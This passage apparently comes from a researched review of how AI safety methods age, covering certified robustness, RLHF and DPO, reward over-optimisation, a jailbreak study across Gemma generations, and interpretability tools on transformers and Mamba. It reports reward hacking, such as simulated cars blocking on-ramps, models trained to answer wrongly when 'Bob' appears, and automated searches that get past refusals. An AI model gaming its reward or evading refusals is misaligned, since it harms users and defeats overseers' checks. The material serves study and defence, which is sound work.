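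Researchers have since applied smoothing to networks that did not exist, or that nobody used in this way, in 2019. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) applies the 2019 theorem to Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, a recent design that learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and certificates almost ten times faster. The method is faster because it replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a simplified version of the network. This requires access to the network's internals, which the 2019 procedure does not need.

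*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids sampling by using a network whose output cannot move further than its input does. If such a network chooses between two labels by whether its output is above or below zero, and the output is 0.8, then no change to the input smaller than 0.8 can flip the label. This certificate takes a single run of the network and holds with certainty, but it severely restricts the architecture. Attention, the central operation of a transformer, has no simple limit on how much it can amplify a change in its input. Hu and colleagues also prove that, for the common type of image filter they consider, only filters that shift the picture (and possibly flip its sign) preserve distances exactly. They therefore use shifts in place of attention and other filters.

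Earlier networks of this kind mostly had at most 32 million weights, and a newer design has up to 2 billion. The larger size raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1 from 14.2% to 22.4%.

| Defence | Images | Permitted change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 93.68% | 73.71%, measured | RobustBench |
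| Adversarial training | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | 75.22% | 42.66%, measured | RobustBench |
| Smoothing (2019) | ImageNet | Total length 1 | 57% | 37%, proved with 99.9% confidence per image | Cohen and colleagues |
| LipNeXt (2026) | ImageNet | Total length 1 | 41.0% | 22.4%, proved | Hu and colleagues |
| LipNeXt (2026) | CIFAR-10 | Total length 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8%, proved | Hu and colleagues |

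Rows with different limits are not directly comparable. An attacker who moves all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes a change of length 1.74, about four times the allowance in the last row. The measured figures for adversarial training therefore cover larger changes than the proved figure for LipNeXt on the same images, but a stronger attack could still lower the measured figures.

### When the threat changes

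A certificate means that the label will not change within a certain distance, not that the label is right. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a useless classifier that gives every image the same label, which wins 75% of the vote each time. With σ = 0.5, the formula certifies every image at a radius of 0.34. Images that an attacker has already altered can also receive certificates. Cullen and colleagues worry that people who hear "guaranteed" will drop their other protections, and suggest that certificates may provide more "security theater" than actual security.

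The guarantee also covers only one kind of change. Rotating a photo by a few degrees leaves it just as recognisable to a person, but alters so many pixels that the change is far larger than any radius in the table. Similarly, adversarial training against small changes to every pixel gives only limited protection against changes measured in another way.

Concern about AI systems has since shifted towards language models that give harmful help or follow instructions hidden in a web page. The theorem still holds, but it is of little use here because text has no obvious equivalent of a small change. Adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. A developer could measure distance by the number of changed words and try to prove that a model's refusal survives any five changes. This still wouldn't cover a request written from scratch, and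 most people who want harmful help have no reason to stay close to a request that the model refuses.

The theorem has hardly any assumptions, and a language model satisfies them, so checking them would not have shown that the theorem would stop being relevant. It stopped being relevant because it guarantees that a label stays the same for nearby inputs, which is no longer the property developers most need.

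Smoothing still works with a language model when the input is numerical. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise to measurements of network traffic before a system based on a language model classifies them as an attack or not. In every case tested, the system withstood more attacks than its certificates guaranteed, as a sound guarantee requires, although the two figures count slightly different sets of examples.

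Small pixel changes also still matter, because many newer models take images as input. Salvatore and colleagues studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They found that the images it confidently matches to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" vary in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a given kind vary in about 20. A set with that many dimensions lies close to almost every image, so a small change to an image is usually enough to move it into the set. The set was just as large when the phrase was gibberish.

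Adversarial training is easier to adapt to text than a certificate is, because the developer can choose the set of permitted inputs and the measure of error. For a language model, these could be all possible prompts and the harm done by the answer. But training must then search all of those prompts for the worst case, and even when the search covers only small changes to pixels, the best adversarial training leaves more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 images misclassified under attack. Salvatore and colleagues expect that making models behave well on all image and text inputs may be harder than the pixel problem, which is still unsolved.

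## Preference training: RLHF's tuned penalty and DPO's derived objective

Language models allow a closer comparison between tuning and theory than image classifiers do. Researchers developed the usual form of RLHF largely by trial and error. In 2023 a Stanford team derived an alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), from the same training objective. Developers have since used both on several generations of models.

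### How RLHF works

In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, usually from a starting model that developers have already fine-tuned on good examples. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that fits people's choices.

Most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the chance that a person picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores *r*:

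P(person picks A) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

A lead of one point means that people pick A 73% of the time, and a lead of three points means 95%.

The reward model learned from answers like those of the starting model, and its scores become less reliable for answers that look very different. Developers therefore subtract a penalty when they train the language model by reinforcement learning, which maximises

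average reward − β × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. It is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, averaged over the trained model's answers. If an answer has become 100 times more likely, the logarithm is about 4.6, so with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers its reward by 0.46 points.

Developers choose β by experiment, or they set a target for the divergence and let a program adjust β to hit it. They had a good reason to want some penalty, but they had no theoretical basis for choosing this one or its strength.

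### What changed between 2017 and 2026

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. People compared short segments of behaviour, and the reward model already relied on the Bradley–Terry assumption, as *B-Pref* (2021) explains. Making 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. The agents learned from scratch, so there was no penalty for moving away from a starting model. Researchers added that penalty when they moved to language models.

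In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The reinforcement learning algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how much each update can change the model and uses an extra network, called a critic, to predict the reward. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that PPO training took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing for the largest models, against 4.9 for the fine-tuning before it. PPO also lowered the model's scores on some public language tests, and OpenAI reduced the drop by mixing ordinary pretraining into the preference training.

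According to *WildTrace* (2026), a typical training recipe by 2026 includes fine-tuning on examples, DPO on comparisons and reinforcement learning, often with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes how GRPO works without a critic. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer counts as good or bad relative to the group's average. The KL penalty is optional.

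Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry assumption have lasted nine years, while the critic, the separate reward model and even the penalty have become optional. One likely reason is that programs now supply many of the rewards. A program that marks maths answers stays accurate as the model moves away from its starting point, so the penalty is less necessary.

### The law of over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when training against a reward model goes too far. Because human judgements were too expensive, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised a language model against each one, and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, even as the smaller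 model's score kept rising.

With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score after reinforcement learning followed

gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. To take made-up values, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5 the gold score peaks at a divergence of about 7 and is back where it started at about 55. For best-of-*n*, which samples *n* answers and keeps the one that the reward model likes most, the curve was d × (a − b × d).

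Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different forms until one fitted. They chose the best-of-*n* formula from experiments with *n* up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it on new data at 60,000. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so a developer could predict where the peak would be. The researchers found no equally clean law for the amount of data.

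The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. Its effect was like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on hyperparameters. PPO's limit on each update seemed to reduce over-optimisation more than the penalty did, but they did not know why.

The law has held up fairly well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. It measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. DeepMind's baseline in the 2026 debate study followed the same pattern. Its reward rose as its accuracy fell, and adding a critic delayed the drop in accuracy.

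An explanation for part of the law came four years after the measurements. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true quality of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain over the starting model is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The gain can therefore rise with the square root of the divergence, as Gao and colleagues had measured, but only up to a ceiling set by the information in the comparisons. Adding comparisons raises this ceiling very slowly. With *p* = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 raises it by about 37%.

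The theorem also implies that the permitted divergence, which developers had tuned by hand, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains for the smallest reward model. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two. The theory does not explain why the gold score eventually falls, because the proof assumes that the reward model is an ideal estimate of quality, so following it further never hurts. Aouad and colleagues also tested only best-of-*n* and a reweighting of sampled answers, not a model trained by reinforcement learning or the choices of real people.

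### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the RLHF objective and used a known formula for the model that maximises it exactly. If π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the best model gives it with probability

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and *Z* rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose there are only two answers, equally likely at first, with rewards of 1 and 0. With β = 1, the better answer's probability rises to 73%, and with β = 0.5, it rises to 88%.

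Nobody can use this formula directly, because *Z* is a sum over every possible answer. But it can be solved for the reward:

r(x,y) = β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and *Z* is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is the chance that a person picks A over B, written entirely in probabilities that a language model can calculate:

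P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D)), where D = β × log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β × log(π(B)/π₀(B))

DPO adjusts the weights to make people's actual choices as likely as possible under this formula. For example, if training has raised A's probability from 1% to 2% and lowered B's from 1% to 0.5%, then with β = 1 the formula predicts that people pick A 80% of the time. If they pick it more often than that, training raises A's probability further relative to B's. DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, and the language model does not have to write new answers during training.

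The derivation relies on several premises:

- People choose between answers as the Bradley–Terry model describes.
- The comparisons cover the kinds of answer that the trained model might give.
- The compared answers came from the starting model, and the developer can calculate that model's probabilities.
- The KL penalty is the right way to limit how far the model moves.

DPO did well in its first experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters and almost no tuning of β. GPT-4 picked DPO's summaries over human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. People chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the original summaries and PPO won 26%.

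*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls DPO the most widely adopted approach to preference-based alignment and attributes this to its simplicity and efficiency. Those advantages come from the derivation, which removes the reward model, but they don't show that the derivation's premises hold.

### Premises that failed

The premise about coverage caused the most trouble. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers. The starting model gives A and B half the time each and never gives C. In the only comparison, A is preferred to B. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once B's probability is zero, so a model that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time is optimal under DPO. A model that exactly optimised the RLHF objective would never give C. The two differ because DPO's loss involves only the answers in the data, whereas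 PPO makes the model write its own answers and penalises those that stray from the starting model.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes a related failure. DPO can widen the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected answers while making both less likely. If the preferred answer falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%, DPO's loss still improves, and the lost probability goes to other answers. In experiments that trained a model to refuse unsafe requests, some of it went to answers with the opposite meaning, so the model became less safe. This happened mainly when the two answers in a pair were similar. A score derived in the paper identifies such pairs, and removing them prevented the damage.

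Rafailov and colleagues intended DPO to be trained on comparisons between the starting model's own answers, and suggested a workaround for borrowed data. That premise now often fails, because developers train small models on answers written by larger commercial systems, whose probabilities they cannot see. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) points out that several proposed fixes for DPO need those probabilities. Its own fix trains several small variants of the model on separate parts of the data and is more cautious where they disagree. It improved on DPO for models of 7, 8 and 34 billion parameters.

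The Bradley–Terry assumption is hard to test because DPO and RLHF both make it. *B-Pref* warned that a wrong model of people's mistakes could lead to wrong conclusions about what they want.

In most of these cases, researchers could use the derivation to find which premise had failed, and the repair followed from that premise. But they needed experiments to discover that something was wrong. Rafailov and colleagues had themselves asked in 2023 whether over-optimisation would occur in DPO.

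### DPO against reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO in nearly all their tests, including dialogue and programming. On contest programming problems, the fine-tuned starting model solved 15.2%, PPO raised this to 22.4%, and DPO lowered it to zero, producing a lot of meaningless code. In safety training from the same starting model, PPO reached a 99.5% rate of safe answers and DPO reached 55.4%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the starting model on safe answers from the same dataset, so that it better matched the comparisons, DPO rose to 71.8%. Repeated rounds of DPO on the model's own answers raised the safe-answer rate to 99.9%, but the answers remained less helpful than PPO's.

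PPO needed careful tuning to perform well. With ordinary settings, it cut the starting model's score on easy programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Three changes raised the score to 44.4%: rescaling the reward, using much larger batches, and slowly updating the penalty's reference model toward the model being trained. None of these changes comes from the RLHF objective, and the last one weakens the penalty's link to the starting model.

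*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), by Ivison and colleagues, compared the two methods on the same data and found smaller differences. PPO was ahead by 1.3 points on reasoning, 2.9 on coding and 2.3 on safety, but 2.5 points behind on truthfulness. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites this work as evidence that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good, although Ivison and colleagues reported PPO ahead on every dataset they tried.

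*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, compared methods that train on the model's own fresh answers with methods, like DPO, that use a fixed dataset. Fresh answers gave better results, and neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data could convincingly explain why, so better data may not close the gap. The fixed-data methods made models better at telling good answers from bad ones but worse at writing good ones. If these findings hold, checking DPO's premises would not fully predict how well it does.

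The survey recommends a third method, SimPO, for most developers, and reserves PPO for cases where the data are limited or the developer can afford four to eight times the training cost. Like DPO, SimPO learns from comparisons between two answers, but it removes part of DPO's derivation by dropping the starting model from the formula. It also adds another setting for the developer to tune, a target margin between the two answers. Results still vary with the task. In *StatLLaMA* (2026), which adapted a language model to statistics, DPO worked better than GRPO.

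### Theory about the penalty

PPO and DPO both assume that a KL penalty limits the damage from errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that it sometimes doesn't, depending on how common very large errors are. Extreme values become rare very quickly in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, but more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

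Suppose that an error in the reward model gives one answer in a million a reward of 1,000, and that the language model learns to give such answers one time in a thousand. The average reward rises by 1, with a KL divergence of about 0.006. If one answer in a trillion gets a reward of a million, giving it one time in a million raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of about 0.00001. If rewards instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 1 takes a divergence of at least 0.5. With heavy tails, the average reward can therefore rise without limit while the divergence stays close to zero and the answers get no better on average.

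If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the theorem implies that weaker penalties lead to ever better answers. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The larger one looked light-tailed on text written by a language model, and the smaller one looked light-tailed on random text, the only kind they tried on it. They also searched for text to which the larger one gave extreme rewards. Making the highest-reward text they found 1% of the answers would have required a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. So the problem does not seem to have affected these models. However, Kwa and colleagues think that errors probably do depend on quality and that future sources of reward could have heavier tails. A bounded reward, such as pass or fail, rules out this failure, though a model may still find a way to cheat the test.

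Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a different penalty from a definition of reward hacking. They assume that the measured reward and the true reward have a correlation of *c* on the behaviour of the starting model. Reward hacking occurs when a trained model does worse on the true reward than the starting model did. With gains in standard deviations, they prove that

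true gain ≥ (1/c) × (measured gain − √((1 − c²) × χ²))

where χ² is another measure of distance from the starting model. For example, with *c* = 0.8, a measured gain of 1.5 and χ² = 4, the true gain is at least 0.375. If χ² grows to 9 for the same measured gain, the theorem guarantees nothing.

This penalty differs from the usual one in two ways. First, the χ² distance rises much faster when unlikely behaviour becomes common. An answer that is now 100 times more likely contributes 4.6 to the average in KL but 99 in χ². In both heavy-tailed examples above, χ² comes out at about 1, so the model can no longer get its extra reward almost for free. (With even heavier tails it still could.)

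Second, the theorem measures distance by the situations the AI system gets into as well as the actions it takes. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the starting policy, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings. In one, a traffic simulation, the measured reward was average speed. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could move freely.

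| Setting (higher is better) | Starting model | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

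Each score is the median true reward from five training runs. Where the researchers tried two versions of the χ² penalty, the score is for the better one. The choice mattered in the traffic simulation, where the weaker version scored −2.18, hardly better than the starting policy. A KL penalty on situations also did well and was the best for pandemic policy, so most of the improvement came from applying the penalty to situations.

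The gain was tiny for chatbots, because a chatbot that gives a single reply never reaches a new situation. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two kinds of penalty to diverge once developers trained language models on conversations with many turns or on work with tools, which developers now do routinely. On this account, the KL penalty on actions suited the models of 2022 but could become less suitable without any visible fault in training. However, the evidence comes from simulations, and the table uses the best strength for each penalty, which the researchers could pick because they knew the true reward. The theorem suggests a strength, but a developer needs to know the correlation *c* to calculate it.

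### From one model generation to the next

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) studied whether safety improves steadily across four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. An automated search adapted 400 harmful requests from a standard set to get past each model's refusals, and a smaller language model judged whether the answers were harmful.

| Model | Parameters | Harmful answers after the search | Harmful answers to the plain requests |
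|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (2024) | 7 billion | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | 9 billion | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | 12 billion | 33.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | 31 billion | 12.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 was the least safe and Gemma 4 the safest, but each model had only three runs of the search and one of the plain requests. Gemma 2's three search results ranged from 9.7% to 30.6%. Every Gemma 3 run was worse than every run of Gemma 2 and Gemma 4, but with three runs each, a comparison of two models cannot give a p-value below 0.10. An earlier version of the study claimed statistical significance because of a software error, and Mitra has withdrawn that claim. A larger model checked 46 answers that the first judge had labeled harmful and gave 34 of them the same label.

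The cause is also uncertain. Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images, and Mitra suspects that the new architecture disturbed what safety training had taught the model about text. But Gemma 4 accepts images too. Other possible causes are a change in the preference training, different data, or a more capable model that gives the search more to exploit. The study therefore can't show whether a particular method aged. It does suggest that safety doesn't automatically carry over from one model to the next, even with the same developer.

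### Patching against the same tests

Between releases, developers test a model, train it to correct the faults they find, and test it again. If the tests stay the same, each round may remove only the faults they can detect. Suppose a model has 100 faults and the tests can detect 60. After enough rounds the tests find nothing, but the other 40 faults remain. A developer who tries many fixes and keeps the one with the best score is also optimising against the tests, much as RLHF optimises against a reward model, so the score may keep rising after real safety has begun to fall. An automated search for training fixes would go through these rounds faster.

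The usual reply is to measure more broadly. If a second, differently built set of tests detects 60% of the 40 remaining faults, 16 are left, and a third set with the same detection rate leaves about 6. This works only if the sets miss different faults, and tests that share a list of harms or a judge are likely to miss the same ones.

The Gemma results support both sides. Requests that the search had adapted to the other generations drew harmful answers from Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time, while a new search against Gemma 3 reached 33.7%. A developer who only replayed old attacks would have thought Gemma 3 much safer than it was. But harmful answers to the plain requests also doubled with Gemma 3, so Mitra goes too far in concluding that fixed benchmarks would miss the rise and fall across generations entirely. Cybercrime requests succeeded 83% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2% on Gemma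 4. A test limited to cybercrime would therefore have made the problem look nearly solved, although misinformation requests still succeeded 53% of the time on Gemma 4.

Unlike a patch, a penalty for moving away from the starting model limits every kind of change, including changes that no test covers. But it does not fix faults that the starting model already has.

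## Interpretability tools when the architecture changes

Behavioural tests can miss a model's faults, so some researchers look for them inside the network. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). Interpretability tools turn these numbers, called activations, into something a person can read or use.

The simplest interpretability tool is a linear probe. A researcher collects, for example, a thousand statements labelled true or false, records the network's activations for each, and fits a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. Steering changes the activations while the model runs. The researcher averages the activations over examples of some behaviour, subtracts the average over examples of its opposite, and adds the difference to the model's activations.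 Circuit analysis traces which parts of a network cause a particular output. All of these tools work on a network's internals, which a new architecture changes, and this is a reason to expect them to age quickly.

### From image networks to transformers

By 2020 Chris Olah and his colleagues had worked out how parts of some image classifiers operate. For example, they found a neuron that responds to cars and traced its inputs to neurons for wheels, windows and car bodies. They called such a group of connected parts a circuit and proposed that different networks learn similar features and circuits, an idea they called universality.

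Olah's team then moved to transformers. In his 2022 post about principles that outlast a paradigm, Wentworth cited the team as a cautionary example. As far as he could tell, they were restarting from roughly nothing, apart from some skills, and he expected them to have to do so again at the next change. A commenter replied that the team had made fast progress on transformers, probably because a lot had carried over, including the ideas of circuits and universality.

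Published work partly supports both of them. The best-known circuit in language models is the induction circuit, which lets a model repeat a pattern from earlier in the text. If a document mentions "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", the model predicts "Curie". A transformer does this mainly with two attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. The first head records at "Curie" that the previous word was "Marie". When "Marie" comes up again, the second head looks for a position with that record and makes "Curie" more likely. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) cites work from 2022 that found this circuit in many transformers, as universality predicts.

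The image classifiers had no attention heads, so Olah's team could not reuse their earlier findings and had to develop new mathematics, which they published in 2021. Studying a network neuron by neuron also carried over poorly. Among transformers trained from different random starting points, only 1% to 5% of neurons had a counterpart in the other models. Wentworth was therefore mostly right about findings and techniques, and the commenter was right about the ideas behind them. The team's speed is weak evidence either way, because nobody knows how long researchers without a background in image networks would have taken.

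Wentworth advised researchers to look, at a minimum, for tools that work on both image and text models, as linear probes already did. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) explains that a 2016 study of probes on image classifiers helped to inspire the tuned lens, a 2023 tool for transformers. The tuned lens fits a linear map to each layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

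### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap.

A layer with two neurons can represent three concepts, A, B and C, as directions 120 degrees apart. To find out how strongly a concept is present, we measure how far the activation points in that concept's direction and count negative results as zero. If only A is present, with strength 1, we get 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, which count as zero, so the result is exactly right. If A and B are both present with strength 1, we get 0.5 for each, which is half the true strength. If all three are present with strength 1, they cancel out and we get zero for each. Superposition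 therefore works only if few concepts are present at a time.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these directions from a model's activations. It has a dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, many more than the layer has neurons. For each activation *x*, it calculates a strength *f* of zero or more for every direction, and rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

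Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. Researchers then look at the texts on which each direction is active and try to name the concept it stands for.

Superposition gives a reason for this objective but doesn't determine its settings. Wang and colleagues used 24,576 directions for layers with 768 numbers, and other researchers have used up to a million. Researchers also have to choose the strength of the penalty, λ, by experiment, and the penalty distorts the result. If a single direction of length 1 is present with strength *a*, the objective is lowest at *f* = *a* − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a strength of 1 comes out as 0.8, and any strength below 0.2 comes out as 0. A smaller λ reduces this error but leaves more directions active at once, so the result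 is harder to interpret.

Researchers have tried to fix such problems with new designs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists eight released between October 2023 and December 2024. One of them, TopK, keeps only the *k* largest strengths, so developers have to tune *k*.

### Moving the tools to recurrent models

A transformer can look back at every earlier token when it processes a new one. Recurrent language models, such as RWKV and state-space models like Mamba, instead compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, called the state, which they update with each new token. They predict text about as well as transformers of the same size and handle long documents with less computation, so they are plausible successors.

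Paulo and colleagues applied steering, the tuned lens and probes to these models. To test the probes, they trained models to answer certain questions wrongly when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly when "Alice" appeared. They then fitted probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". A good probe would find the right answer in the activations even when the model gave the wrong one. They compared Mamba with BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same data.

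| Tool | Measure | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Largest change in the probability of a behaviour | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Probe fitted by logistic regression | AUROC for the right answer | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Probe from the difference between averages | AUROC for the right answer | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Detector for Bob's prompts, built from logistic regression probes | AUROC for telling Bob from Alice | 0.84 | 0.79 |

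AUROC is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the tools largely work "out-of-the-box". The tuned lens's predictions also improved from layer to layer, as they do on transformers.

Mamba's lead in the second row does not deserve much weight, because the figures are averages over eleven tasks and nearly half of the difference comes from multiplication. In both models, the probes did little better than guessing on modular arithmetic and square numbers, and steering hardly affected flattery.

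These tools transferred because both architectures have a residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output, and all three tools read or change that total. They might not work on an architecture without one. Paulo and colleagues did not try circuit analysis, which depends much more on a network's particular parts.

Wang and colleagues tested SAEs and one circuit. They trained SAEs on every layer of Mamba and of Pythia, a transformer of similar size, then ran both models on a million tokens of text. For each Pythia feature (one SAE direction and the texts on which it is active), they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity was most closely correlated with it. These best matches had an average correlation of 0.74. The average was 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random starts, and 0.81 between two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model. So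 changing the architecture made only slightly more difference than retraining Pythia from a different random start. Individual neurons showed almost no match.

That comparison probably makes Mamba's match look slightly closer than it is, because Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, which gives each feature twice as many possible matches. The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Both models were trained on the same text, so the similarity may come from the text and might not extend to a model trained on something else.

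Mamba has no attention heads, but like transformers it has an induction circuit. A component that mixes neighbouring tokens combines "Marie" and "Curie" and writes the pair into the state one token late, when the model processes the word after "Curie". Wang and colleagues don't know why Mamba delays this step. The algorithm is otherwise the same as in transformers, which is good evidence for universality, though they did not measure how similar the two circuits are.

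Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse*, report an even stronger result, that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a Pythia feature. This adds little evidence, because they chose the alignment threshold after looking at their own data, and even the best pair was active together on only 41% of the tokens where at least one of the two was active. They also did not check how well random pairs would score. Their study does show that transfer can take extra work. They could download an SAE for Pythia but had to train their own for Mamba, because no robust public one existed for the layers they needed.

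A harder test is to apply SAEs to the state itself, which transformers don't have. In several newer recurrent models, each token adds a matrix to the state, and an ordinary SAE's directions have the wrong shape to replace it. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, instead built a dictionary of matrices, each the product of two lists of 128 numbers. Young then replaced a model's own update with the best dictionary entry and let the model continue. In a small Qwen model, this kept the final predictions closer to normal than deleting the update did in 92.4% of 4,851 cases. The figure was 88.1% for a Mamba-2 model. Doing better than deletion is a weak test. Even so, the same method did no better than chance on a Qwen model with five times as many parameters, so a difference in size can make a tool fail even within one family of models.

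Young trained dictionaries from different random starts and found that they shared fewer than 1% of their entries. So at least in this case, many of the entries may not be units the model uses.

### Whether sparse autoencoders are useful

Hua's expectation that such tools would carry over therefore holds up fairly well for SAEs. But a tool that transfers isn't necessarily useful, and most work on usefulness has studied transformers, the architecture SAEs were first made for.

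Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on raw activations with probes trained on the strengths of an SAE's features. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They expected SAEs to help most when labelled examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong, because a probe should be less likely to overfit a few meaningful features than thousands of raw activation values.

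To keep the comparison fair, the study simulated a researcher who tries several ordinary methods, keeps the one that scores best on validation data, and applies it to new data. It then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the results. With plenty of good data, the researcher would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and get slightly worse results than without that option. SAE probes did not help with scarce or unbalanced data either. With wrong labels, where validation data would mislead the researcher, an SAE probe did no better than logistic regression.

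SAE probes also tended to do worse when the test data differed from the training data. One SAE feature that seemed to represent living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 in French translations. The feature activated most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one, so its label was too broad.

Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues think this could come from a weak comparison. SAE probes that used only the last token beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token, but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could too. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested the eight SAE designs and found a slight upward trend over time, but it was not statistically significant.

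Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used in training. SAEs did worse than linear probes, and in 2025 the team stopped prioritising fundamental SAE research "for the moment". Neel Nanda, who runs the team, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

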